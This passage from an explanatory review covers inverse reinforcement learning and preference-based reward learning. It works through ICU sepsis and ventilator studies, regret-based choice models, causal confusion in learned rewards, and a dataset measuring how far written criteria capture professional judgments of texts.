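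To do this, a small neural network scored every four-hour step, using 48 measurements and the doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. The total for a patient, R, covered at most 72 hours around the diagnosis. For each pair, training tried to minimise

w × ln(1 + exp(m − (R₁ − R₂))),

where R₁ belongs to the patient with the higher score. With w = 1 and m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Tan and colleagues made both numbers larger when the scores were further apart, so a 5 against a 1 counted for more than a 5 against a 4. They made w smaller when the summaries contained little about sepsis.

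Three clinician co-authors checked the scoring by rating 150 summaries themselves. The language model gave exactly the same score as an individual clinician 72 per cent of the time, and two clinicians agreed exactly 74 per cent of the time. Almost all the remaining scores were one point apart. This is good evidence that the model scored the summaries much as a clinician would. However, Tan and colleagues do not report that any clinician reviewed the learned reward function or the treatment policies based on it.

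In patients held back from training, the learned reward had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores (1 would mean an identical order). It correlated more strongly with recovery, measured as days alive without organ support, than a reward based only on survival did (0.48 compared with 0.38). The survival reward correlated more strongly with deaths (−0.64 compared with −0.57). When the researchers shuffled the scores among the patients and repeated the training, no correlation exceeded 0.12 in size.

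They then trained policies on this reward and three others, using the same algorithm and records. None of these policies was used to treat patients, so the researchers measured how far each patient's actual doses were from a policy's recommendations. They then checked whether patients with larger gaps did worse, adjusting for age, initial severity and other illnesses. The table gives the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the gap.

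| Basis of the policy | Days alive without organ support, out of 7 | Time until shock resolved | Odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | −0.84 | +7.8 hours | × 1.62 |
| Survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 hours | × 1.65 |
| Organ failure and lactate | −0.64 | +5.4 hours | × 1.65 |
| Early-warning score | −0.49 | +6.5 hours | × 1.36 |
| Random doses | +0.21 | −4.2 hours | × 0.99 |

Patients whose treatment was close to the new policy recovered faster, and this association was stronger than for the other policies. The new policy did about as well on mortality as the best of the others. It still did better than the others on both measures of recovery among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

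Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations and don't establish that following the policy would help anyone. The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because patients whose doctors departed further from random advice came out of shock four hours sooner, even though that advice wasn't based on their condition. This is probably because random advice usually includes a fair amount of treatment, so the patients whose treatment differed most from it were those who needed little or none. The difference between treatment and advice therefore partly measures how ill a patient was. The new policy tends to recommend less treatment than the others, so some of its lead may have the same cause.

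### Judging the decision or the outcome

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute the usual assumption that a judge comparing two clips adds up the rewards visible in each and tends to prefer the higher total. In one of their examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost points so far, yet most people would probably say it was driven better.

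One proposal is that people compare clips of behavior by their *regret*, which is how far each decision falls short of the best one available. For action a in situation s, regret is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where V*(s) is the expected total reward from acting optimally starting in s, and Q*(s,a) is the expected total from taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps.

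The difference between judging by outcome and judging by regret is large when luck plays a part. In the dosing example, a safe pressure was worth 8.96 points and each unit of drug took away 2.04. Suppose one type B patient gets the low dose, which has a 20 per cent chance of working, and it works. Another gets the high dose, which has a 90 per cent chance, and it fails. The low dose scores 13 points higher on outcome, so a judge who went by outcome would almost never prefer the high dose. But the high dose scores about 2.2 points better on regret, and a judge who went by that would prefer it 90 per cent of the time. An algorithm that assumed the wrong kind of judge would mistake doctors' luck for good decisions.

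Knox and colleagues tested the idea on 1,812 comparisons by 50 people recruited online, who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The regret model predicted their answers slightly better than the usual model. It gave the answers people chose a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the usual model and 50 per cent for guessing. With larger sets of comparisons, both models led to near-optimal driving, but the usual model did worse than driving at random without a second batch of comparisons collected specifically to improve it.

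The main objection to the regret model is that it credits judges with too much knowledge. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that requires the judge to understand only what would follow from the policy under evaluation, not from the best possible one. The objection is weaker for professionals, who are more likely than online volunteers to know what the best decision would have been.

Judges who look ahead can cause a different error. An editor may prefer a reporter who phones another source, because calls usually lead to a better story. If an algorithm treats the call itself as the reward, the best policy might be to phone sources forever. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this can happen in a model with three situations: a waiting state worth 0, an intermediate step worth −1 and a valuable goal that can be reached only occasionally.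 If judges compare single steps and take future benefits into account, the usual method learns a high reward for the intermediate step. A program trained on that reward stays at the intermediate step permanently, which is the worst possible result.

The problem comes from the choice model, not the comparisons. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) adds the judge's expectations about the future to the model and shows that an algorithm can then infer the goals, whatever those expectations are.

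### Features that accompany good work

A reward function can predict judges' answers very well and still be wrong about what they value. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. They generated the answers from a known reward function, so inconsistent judges could not explain the errors.

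| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success using the learned reward | Success using the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot nearly always approached the patient's face from the front, so the spoon's position along one axis predicted its distance from the mouth well. The learned reward favoured moving further along that axis, even past the mouth, so a robot trained on it would move the spoon behind the patient's head. The test comparisons did not reveal the mistake because few if any of them included such a movement.

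The robot also performed worse when its reward function had no data about the food. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97 to 4 per cent.

The sepsis reward could have a similar flaw. Tan and colleagues compared different patients, and a patient with a mild illness will usually have a better discharge summary than a dying one, however well each was treated. If doctors give the highest doses to the patients least likely to recover, high doses may look like a sign of bad treatment. The 48 measurements account for some of the difference in severity, but not for anything that only the doctor could see.

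One remedy is to keep asking for comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did. A judge who saw the spoon go behind the patient's head would immediately reject that behavior. In medicine, this would mean asking clinicians to compare proposed treatments on paper, since nobody should try them on patients first. Tien and colleagues also suggest asking people which features are irrelevant. In the itch task, they greatly improved performance by giving the reward function a feature it had failed to construct, which recorded whether a proper scratch had taken place. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) goes further and collects reasons along with preferences. Experts with a tacit standard can give only some of their reasons, but even a partial reason may rule out a misleading feature.

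### Judging on a screen

An expert comparing two plans on a screen has time to think, sees only what the researchers chose to display, and will not have to face the patient or client afterwards. These judgments may reflect what the profession says it values more than what its members enforce at work. This is plausible, but the closest evidence comes from volunteers rather than professionals.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the rules of a delivery game and then varied how they collected comparisons between clips. Showing each clip's regret made people's preferences follow regret more closely, and showing its total reward made them follow total reward more closely. Training people to judge by one of these measures had a similar effect. Rewording the question also changed the answers in some settings.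 Everyone had learned the same scoring rules, so the differences came from how the comparisons were collected.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity to get answers that fit the algorithm's assumptions. It is also a risk when the goal is to discover a tacit standard, because training the judges may replace that standard with the researchers' own. It might be safer to specify what the expert should judge, such as the decision given what was known at the time, and let the expert decide what makes it good.

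The objection is weaker for professionals who already work by reviewing things on a screen, such as editors comparing drafts or radiologists looking at images. A comparison can closely resemble their work, including the moments when colleagues enforce the standard, but it is a poorer substitute for bedside care.

### Combining the two sources

Hospitals already have large numbers of demonstrations, which are good evidence of what experts do under real pressure and with real consequences. Comparisons are better for learning about mistakes, rare cases and trade-offs that happen to be missing from those records. What each could determine with unlimited data is a separate, mathematical question.

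The dosing example shows how comparisons and demonstrations can work together. Records of type A patients alone fitted three very different doctors, and it took type B patients to tell them apart. A researcher who can ask questions would not have to wait for a type B patient, because a few questions about an imaginary one would probably identify the right doctor.

Palan (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, turned this idea into an algorithm for robots called DemPref. A single choice between two options provides very little information for learning a complicated reward function, so DemPref first uses demonstrations to narrow the possibilities and then uses comparisons to choose among the rest. In simulations, it needed significantly fewer questions than a method that used comparisons alone. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources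 of Human Feedback* (2020) also uses demonstrations first and comparisons second, and it selects questions that people can answer.

Another approach is to create comparisons from the demonstrations. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a 2018 extension of Christiano and colleagues' method that assumed a human's play was always preferable to the program's. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) pairs each position an expert chose for a component on a computer chip with a random alternative and marks the expert's choice as better. This can produce a very large number of comparisons with very little effort, but the experts never judged the alternatives, and some of the random positions may have been just as good.

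## What has been recovered from the records of real clinicians?

Intensive care is the best-studied setting for IRL from ordinary professional records. Staff and monitors record some vital signs several times an hour, and doctors repeatedly adjust the same few treatments, so one patient's stay can supply dozens of decisions. Doctors also have guidelines but no agreed way of applying them. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the many possible causes of hypotension.

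The MIMIC-III database is free for researchers and covers about 40,000 adults who stayed in the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The main studies all use it, so they describe practice at one hospital, and doctors elsewhere may have different priorities.

### Learning without experiments

Most IRL algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, have to test one candidate policy after another. This is easy in a driving simulator, but a hospital record contains only the outcomes of treatments that doctors chose. If a candidate policy withholds vasopressors from patients in shock, the record contains almost no evidence of what would happen to them.

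A program may fill gaps in the records incorrectly. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis policy that recommended less treatment for the sickest patients. Researchers had written its reward function by hand, with penalties for organ failure. Doctors had treated the sickest patients aggressively, but these patients still had high organ-failure scores, so aggressive treatment was followed by low rewards. The records didn't include what happens to such patients without treatment. IRL can make the same error each time it revises the reward function, because each revision requires a new policy.

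One precaution is to start the search close to what the doctors did. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* first trains a network to copy doctors' vasopressor doses, using records of 17,898 patients with sepsis, and only then searches for a reward function. Without the copying step, the search did not converge. With it, the learned policy matched the doctors' choice among five dose levels 79 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the copying network. Copying first does not guarantee a close match, since two older IRL methods that started the same way matched only 39 and 36 per cent of the time.

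The program also needs to predict how a patient will respond to a treatment. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's program finds the most similar recorded patients who received that treatment and uses what happened to one of them as its prediction. This keeps the predictions close to real cases, but it works poorly for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

Comparing similar patients can still be misleading, because doctors give the strongest treatment to the patients they are most worried about. Chang and colleagues therefore gave more weight to unusual decisions. Suppose doctors give a drug to half of all patients but to 90 per cent of those who resemble a particular patient. In that group, each treated case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each untreated case gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The correction works only if the record includes everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome.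 It also fails if doctors always give such patients the drug, because there are then no untreated cases to weight more heavily.

### A reward function that a doctor could read

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez adapted adversarial IRL to fixed records and trained two versions on their 16,502 patients. One used an ordinary neural network for the reward. The other was designed for a doctor to check and used five measurements that the researchers chose with clinicians: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove) and lactate (which often rises in shock). Each measurement could be low, medium or high, which gave 3⁵ = 243 combinations to value. A penalty pushed most of the values towards zero, leaving about 73 that mattered.

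Making the reward readable reduced its accuracy. There were 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. For patients held back from training, the copying policy chose the same combination as the doctor 74 per cent of the time, the neural-network version 71 per cent and the readable version 64 per cent. Most misses were one dose level away, but the main mismatches were at high doses. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that five measurements are too few to explain what doctors do in extreme cases.

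A practising intensive-care doctor then reviewed the readable version. He agreed that high blood pressure and good urine output deserved high rewards, because raising them is the aim of both treatments. The learned cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The cut-off for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected. He thought one possible reason was that a doctor might act at 55 to keep the patient from reaching 47.

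He was less convinced by the values in the middle of the scale. In some places, the reward function penalised abnormal creatinine more than abnormal blood pressure, although fluids and vasopressors have little effect on creatinine. The middle values also changed order when the researchers reran the program, while the highest and lowest stayed much the same. The middle values are therefore probably at least partly artefacts.

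The most interesting result was that the reward function favoured healthier heart rates, lactate and creatinine, even though the treatments do not directly target them. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that clinicians may be trying to keep these measurements healthy without stating it as a goal. But a patient whose blood pressure recovers often improves in other ways too, so these improvements may be by-products of treatment rather than goals. Clinicians had also helped to choose the five measurements, so the analysis could not have revealed one that nobody had thought of.

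The doctor said that seeing the rewards increased his confidence that he and his colleagues were pursuing the goals they believed they were. But this was one doctor, and he thought of a reason for the 47 only after seeing it. Asking several doctors for their cut-offs first would have been a stricter test. Approval is also least informative about the tacit part of a standard, because a doctor who cannot state a criterion may not recognise it as a number in a chart.

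The study's own example of an unstated goal was keeping the vasopressor dose low, but its reward function could not have included that goal explicitly. As in Fu and colleagues' method, the reward depends only on the patient's condition, so a high dose can reduce the score only by making one of the five measurements worse. The reward function in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* does include treatments. It scores a high dose above no drug when blood pressure is low, and the reverse once the pressure is stable. Clinical experts found this scoring sensible, but it is very close to the rule "if the pressure is low, give a vasopressor", which IRL was supposed to explain.

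### Curves and straight lines

Doctors give a vasopressor now for the sake of the patient's blood pressure over the next few hours. Chang and colleagues therefore applied the reward to the patient's predicted condition after each possible treatment, instead of the condition that prompted it. Their reward function is a sum of curves,

R = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where each x is a predicted measurement, such as heart rate, and each f is a curve that a doctor can look at on its own. This let them include 29 measurements, compared with five in the earlier study, but the value of one measurement can never depend on another. A reward function with weights, like the one in the dosing example, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

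They first tested the method in a sepsis simulator, where they could choose the true reward and check whether IRL found it. The simulated patients had four changing vital signs and could receive eight combinations of treatment. In one test, the true reward was highest when heart rate, blood pressure and blood sugar were in the middle of their ranges. A program following the best possible policy for this reward supplied 5,000 demonstrations.

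The table compares three versions of the method. The "distance" is the gap between the recovered and true curves after rescaling, so 0 would be a perfect match. γ is the discount factor.

| Reward function | Score earned, γ = 0.9 | Distance | Score earned, γ = 0.5 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, predicted condition | −6.45 | 0.47 | −1.00 | 0.55 |
| Curves, current condition | −0.93 | 0.36 | −0.357 | 0.42 |
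| Curves, predicted condition | −0.89 | 0.28 | −0.357 | 0.35 |
| Expert, using the true reward | −0.88 | 0 | −0.356 | 0 |

Reward functions built from curves clearly did better than those built from straight lines, and using the predicted condition brought them closer to the true reward. But when γ was 0.5, the two versions with curves earned the same score, almost equal to the expert's, although one was noticeably further from the true reward. In another test, where the true reward consisted of straight lines, one method earned 0.343, compared with the expert's 0.345, even though its line for blood sugar sloped the wrong way. A policy can therefore perform almost as well as the expert's while the reward function behind it misrepresents what the expert wants.

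The simulator also made the problem easier than it is in a hospital, because the demonstrations were optimal and the program had an exact model of how patients would respond. The results show that the method can get close to a known reward under these conditions. That is necessary, but it doesn't establish that the method got close to the rewards of real doctors.

Chang and colleagues tested seven methods, including plain copying, on 9,404 real intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into two-hour steps, with four levels each of fluid and vasopressor. All seven matched between 72 and 75 per cent of the doctors' decisions. The method that used straight lines matched 74.8 per cent and the one that used curves matched 74.7 per cent, but they produced very different reward functions.

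The curve for mean blood pressure rose once pressure passed 65 and fell again after 100, which agreed well with a reward function clinicians had written for an earlier study. The curve for lactate fell sharply above 2, as it should. The straight lines gave higher rewards for higher lactate, lower systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat) and deeper coma, all absurd goals for treating hypotension.

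One reason is that a straight line cannot represent a healthy middle range. Body temperature should stay between about 36 and 38 degrees, but a line can only treat higher temperatures as always better or always worse. This doesn't explain the result for coma, because more consciousness is always better and a line can represent that. Chang and colleagues think that the method compensates for a bad fit on one measurement by reversing the sign of a correlated one.

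To see how this can happen, suppose that a doctor cares only about getting mean pressure up to 70.

| Mean pressure | Systolic pressure | True reward | 2 × mean − systolic − 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 | 150 | 10 | 10 |

The formula in the last column fits all three patients perfectly. It also implies that lower systolic pressure is better, although the doctor never considered systolic pressure. The negative weight on systolic pressure only cancels the rise in mean pressure above 70.

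Some curves also wrongly gave high rewards to a systolic pressure of around 200 and a heart rate of 20, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the method or consider unlikely to be right. Their comparison with guidelines helps expose such errors, but it is less useful for finding a tacit standard, because a recovered preference that departs from the written guidance will look like an error even if doctors have it. Many of the normal ranges also came from general health websites, and what is normal for a healthy adult may not be what a doctor aims for in a patient in shock.

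### Two sets of weights, the same decisions

Yu and colleagues studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give meanwhile. They divided each stay into ten-minute steps, with two ventilator settings (on and off) and four levels of the sedative propofol. They wrote a seven-part reward function with advice from clinicians, so only the weights had to be inferred.

They first tried Abbeel and Ng's method, but it never converged. The feature totals depended heavily on how long patients stayed and how often they went on and off the ventilator, which depended on factors such as bed shortages. They switched to Bayesian IRL, which calculates how probable each set of weights is, given the doctors' decisions. This method assumes that doctors are more likely to choose actions with higher expected total reward. They trained the program on 566 admissions and tested it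 on another 141.

The table compares the learned weights with a policy that simply gave all seven parts the same weight.

| | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs in a safe range | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Sudden changes in vital signs | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Staying off it | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Being off it with poor oxygen measures | 0.14 | 0.08 |
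| Each further period on it | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Going back on it | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| **Ventilator decisions matched** | **99.6%** | **99.7%** |
| **Sedative decisions matched** | **53.9%** | **54.2%** |
| **Both matched** | **53.5%** | **53.9%** |

The figure of 99.7 per cent is therefore only 0.1 percentage points higher than the result without inferring the weights. Even 99.6 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a ventilator usually stays as it is from one ten-minute step to the next. The test admissions averaged about 1,060 steps each. If doctors switched the ventilator on once and off once per admission, a rule of never changing anything would match them 99.8 per cent of the time. Riachi and colleagues make a similar criticism and say the test should have measured how well the policy identified the rare changes.

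Yu and colleagues concluded from the learned weights that doctors prioritise keeping vital signs stable and limiting further time on the ventilator. The match with doctors' decisions does not support this conclusion, since a policy with no such priorities matched almost equally well. Three sets of randomly chosen weights matched only 14 to 24 per cent of the combined decisions, so the records did rule out some accounts of what doctors value, but they left at least two very different ones. Riachi and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity arose because the parts of the reward overlap. For example, taking a patient off the ventilator too early disturbs the vital signs and leads to more hours on the ventilator, so a penalty for any one of these discourages all of them.

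The weights are also hard to interpret individually. The weight of 0.28 for further time on the ventilator applies every ten minutes, while the weight of 0.02 for going back on it applies to a rare event, so the numbers do not mean that doctors consider the first 14 times as important. Yu and colleagues describe the weight for further ventilator time as a penalty, but their printed formula adds it to the reward instead of subtracting it. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, the largest weight rewards keeping patients on the ventilator.

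Another result casts doubt on whether the weights describe good practice. Yu and colleagues treated patients who came off the ventilator successfully the first time as the expert cases, but the policy matched only 45 per cent of sedative decisions for these patients, compared with 63 per cent for patients who went on the ventilator more than once. *Smart Imitator* criticises earlier methods for treating clinicians' decisions as optimal.

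### What counts as success?

Matching doctors' decisions is the most common test because it requires only the record, but the match rate means little without a comparison. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ordinary IRL matched 63 per cent of decisions about hypotension using the time and 14 clinical measurements. It still matched 55 per cent using only the time, with no information about the patient's condition.

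A high match can also come from the copying that keeps IRL stable. When Chang and colleagues removed the part of training that kept the policy close to the doctors' decisions early on, its match fell from 75 to 13 per cent. They warn that accuracy on a fixed record does not directly measure the quality of the reward. In their own results, for example, the policy with straight lines was among the two best at matching the doctors, even though it prescribed only fluids, never vasopressors.

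Testing a policy one decision at a time has a further problem, which is that each test starts from a situation that the doctors' own earlier decisions produced. If the policy treated a patient from beginning to end, its small differences from the doctors could add up and lead to situations that are rare in the record. This matters for anyone who hopes to use the reward to train a new policy. Tan and colleagues point out that such a policy has no chance to explore, so its behavior depends heavily on the reward function.

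Of the usual tests, only recovery of a known reward directly measures what IRL is supposed to achieve, but researchers can use it only when they have written the reward themselves. They still use the simulator from Chang and colleagues' study for this purpose. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, reduces the simulator to 128 situations. With real records, checking a reward function with a clinician or against guidelines can expose a bad one, and comparing its predictions with clinicians' recorded decisions can rule out one that predicts badly. However, many different reward functions may pass all three tests.

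By these tests, the best-supported finding from real records is that doctors treating hypotension try to avoid very low blood pressure and poor urine output. The values at the extremes were stable when Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez repeated the analysis, they made sense to a clinician, and Chang and colleagues found similar preferences with a different method. However, any intensive-care doctor could have stated these preferences. The evidence is much weaker for how doctors trade one goal against another, which they find hard to state.

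### Changing the patient

A more demanding test is to change one thing about a patient and see whether the policy responds sensibly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) applied this test to two sepsis treatment policies. Neither used IRL, but the same test would work for a policy based on a recovered reward. The first policy was trained to copy doctors, and its inputs included their earlier doses. The second was trained with both copying and reinforcement learning, and its only input was the patient's condition.

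The first policy predicted doctors' doses much more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 compared with 0.0742 for the second. Ren and Liao then raised each patient's lactate in 15 steps and left everything else the same. They expected the doses to rise, because guidelines recommend using lactate to guide treatment. The second policy increased treatment by about 10 per cent over the full range. The first reduced it by about 15 per cent at moderate to high lactate levels, though doses partly recovered at the highest levels.

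Ren and Liao think the first policy had learned from patients near the end of life. When doctors and families decide to stop trying to prolong a patient's life, doctors may withdraw vasopressors while lactate is very high. This explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao could not check it directly because the records do not mark which patients were receiving comfort care.

They also compared patients whose only change was a fall in blood pressure with patients who had the same fall plus a faster heart rate and higher lactate. The first policy treated both groups almost identically, whereas the second increased its vasopressor dose more steeply for the sicker patients. On newer records from the same hospital, the first policy gave the sicker patients less vasopressor.

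This is a better test than matching because it can distinguish policies that agree on ordinary patients. But changing lactate alone may create patients who could not exist, and the guidelines that supply the right answer cover only the explicit part of the standard. To test the tacit part, researchers could show the altered patients to several clinicians and compare their judgments with the policy's.

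The comfort-care cases also raise a problem for the reward functions described above, which do not change during a patient's stay. When a doctor withdraws a vasopressor in these cases, the goal has changed from keeping the patient alive to keeping the patient comfortable, so the withdrawal is not a mistake. A single reward function will mix the two goals.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) uses a method called THEMES, which allows a clinician's goal to change over time. THEMES divides each record into stretches of time and infers how the reward differs between them. It did better than every method Islam compared it with on three sets of clinical records. This suggests that fixed rewards miss something about how clinicians work, but it does not prove that clinicians' goals changed where THEMES divided the records.

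Islam also used a live classroom to test a policy learned from demonstrations, whereas none of the hospital studies let a policy treat patients. Students using a program that teaches probability chose how to work on each problem, and the policy intervened only when their choice differed from its own. These students scored significantly higher on the final test than students who used the same kinds of exercise without adaptive guidance. As with the Stanford helicopter, this is better evidence that the policy was useful than that it captured the demonstrators' reasons.

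## How much of the standard for written professional work can be learned?

Most of what an editor or a reviewer judges is on the page, whereas doctors act on things that never reach the hospital record. Many professions also publish their judgments of written work. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled CreativePreferences, a dataset of 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments of them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, they used it to estimate how much of what people prefer a list of written criteria can capture, and how much more a neural network can learn from the judgments themselves.

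### Judgments that people had already made

The dataset covers seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Spangher and colleagues turned it into 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting which papers win awards or which articles editors put on the homepage. Some of the judgments come from gatekeepers who accept or reject work, such as software maintainers deciding whether to merge a proposed change. Others come from experts who pick the best items from a pool, such as prize juries, and the rest come from communities that vote, follow or cite.

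Nobody compared texts specifically for the study, so the wording of a question could not have influenced the judgments. But such judgments also depend on things other than quality. Maintainers may reject a good change because they have other priorities, and citations measure how much attention a paper received.

The figure of 317 million overstates how much professional judgment the dataset contains. Reactions to news organisations' tweets account for 219 million, and votes on jokes for another 76 million. Only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest are recorded only as totals. This matters less for the results because Spangher and colleagues analyse each task separately.

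### Programs, written criteria and a trained network

For each task, they compared three models:

1. The first uses only programs. For a change to a piece of software, for example, a program can count how many tests passed before the change and fail after it.
2. The second adds written criteria, which a large language model applies to each text. One criterion for a mathematical answer is that every inference is warranted. One for a story is that a reader would not stumble when reading it aloud.
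3. The third, which they call the full model, is a language model trained on the texts and the judgments. It can also use the scores from the programs and criteria.

The researchers ran four search algorithms that examine preferred and rejected texts and propose criteria that distinguish them. They also drew on a bank of 53,413 human-written criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

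They scored each model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen text from the other group. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The *verifiability gap* is the second model's AUC minus the first's, and the *articulability gap* is the third's minus the second's. To compare tasks, they calculated the share of the predictable preference that the written criteria capture:

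share = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5).

For upvotes on short stories in the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria therefore account for 0.165/0.292, or about 57 per cent, of what the full model could predict, which leaves a gap of 43 per cent. Readers may have had many other reasons for upvoting that the full model missed, and a weaker full model would have given the same criteria a higher share.

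### Missing criteria and false cues

Overlooked criteria probably explain little of the gap. On the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that an endless search would raise it only to 0.668.

The estimate uses capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to work out how many species they have not yet seen. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a proportion μ of its proposals were new, then the criteria still missing should add at most about

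G × μ / (1 − μ).

For example, if the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would be worth about 0.001. The formula assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so one rare but important criterion could make it wrong. Spangher and colleagues checked the estimate by cutting their searches short at 30 different points and comparing it with what the searches went on to find, and it held every time.

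Better wording of the criteria added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and a better judge would have added at most about 0.03. More sophisticated ways of combining the criteria made no difference. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the full model's ranking of the stories from the criteria, but the correlation was only 0.56. The part they could not reconstruct accounted for 85 per cent of the gap, so the full model was using something in the texts that the criteria did not measure.

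That something might still be unrelated to quality. A network could learn, for instance, that popular posts tend to be a certain length or come from a certain period. To find such cues, the researchers scrambled texts to see whether the model could still predict the verdict. They also checked whether apparent signs of quality only accompanied something else, since horror prompts, for example, may attract both first-person stories and more upvotes. Finally, they had a language model review the list. To remove a cue's influence, they compared texts only with others that shared it, deleted it from the texts, or subtracted its effect from the scores. When they planted false cues as a test, such as a footnote mark on 55 per cent of the popular jokes and 15 per cent of the others, the procedure found all of them.

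On the story task, these corrections lowered the full model's AUC by 0.05, towards an estimated floor of 0.73. The published share of 57 per cent appears to use the uncorrected score. Spangher and colleagues put the part that only the full model captures at 34 to 43 per cent. Combining their floor for the full model with their ceiling for the criteria would reduce that part to about 27 per cent. A gap remains, but its size depends heavily on the corrections.

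### Differences between fields

According to the main text, written criteria capture at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Some individual tasks fall outside these ranges.

| Task or field | Share captured by written criteria |
|---|---|
| Coding, individual tasks | 72–92% |
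| Mathematics, individual tasks | 74–92% |
| Jokes: upvotes | about 85% |
| Academic papers: prizes | 64% |
| Academic papers: acceptance | 61% |
| Academic papers: citations | 58% |
| Stories: upvotes | 57% |
| Stories: experts' best-of lists | 100% |

The three results for academic papers average 61 per cent, so the ranges in the main text are probably averages for whole fields. The last row also shows that the abstract's claim of gaps in all domains is true of every field but not of every task.

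Other parts of the paper are also slightly inconsistent. The abstract lists patents among the areas with gaps, but an appendix marks the patent task as withdrawn because the material given to every model depended on the outcome the models were supposed to predict. The researchers also withheld the full model's result for merged software changes because they had not trained that model in the standard way. The paper counts 42 tasks in one place, 44 datasets in another and 47 groups of texts in a third. The order of the tasks looks more reliable than the exact percentages, since it hardly changed when the researchers recalculated the shares with a different measure (correlation of 0.93).

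Programs alone captured between 13 and 80 per cent of the predictable preference. In mathematics, checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria about clarity and completeness of argument did better, at about 0.65. Many of the rejected answers are probably correct too, so the asker is choosing the one that explains best.

Spangher and colleagues expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but written criteria did well there while programs did badly. One of the two strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, which a comedian might recognise as a rule of the craft. The other was how likely the joke was to be shared. This nearly restates the verdict, and it works because the language model applying it has already learned a lot about which jokes spread. A standard can therefore count as articulated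 in this study even if the words would not help a person write a better joke.

### Who did the judging

When the criteria and the full model choose different texts, people's actual choices can show which was closer. The difference was largest for citations, where the full model chose the paper that was later heavily cited 4.4 times as often as the criteria did in these disagreements. The odds in its favor were 2.1 to 1 for conference acceptance, 1.5 to 1 for story upvotes and 1.3 to 1 for the papers that conferences chose to highlight. The 4.4 to 1 result is therefore far from typical, and it measures citations by other academics rather than reviewers' decisions. The full model's advantage was positive in only 13 of the 16 tasks tested, although the main text states that it did better in every task where the two differed.

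Experts' selections were the easiest to put into words and community votes were the hardest. The gap also tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (rank correlation 0.46 over 28 tasks). Spangher and colleagues consider this consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a whole group.

Another possible explanation is that a crowd contains several groups with opposite tastes, which would cancel out in a single list of criteria. The researchers tested this in eight tasks by building separate lists for each subfield, and the gap hardly changed. Experts on a jury may also prefer work whose merits they can defend to one another, which would make their choices easier to describe, but the study doesn't test this.

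Experts' choices were the easiest to describe, which counts slightly against the idea that experts know more than they can tell. But algorithms found most of the descriptions by studying the outcomes, so a jury's choices may follow a pattern that an algorithm can describe and the jurors cannot. Different groups in one profession may also apply different standards, since the criteria that predict citations agreed only weakly with those that predict prizes.

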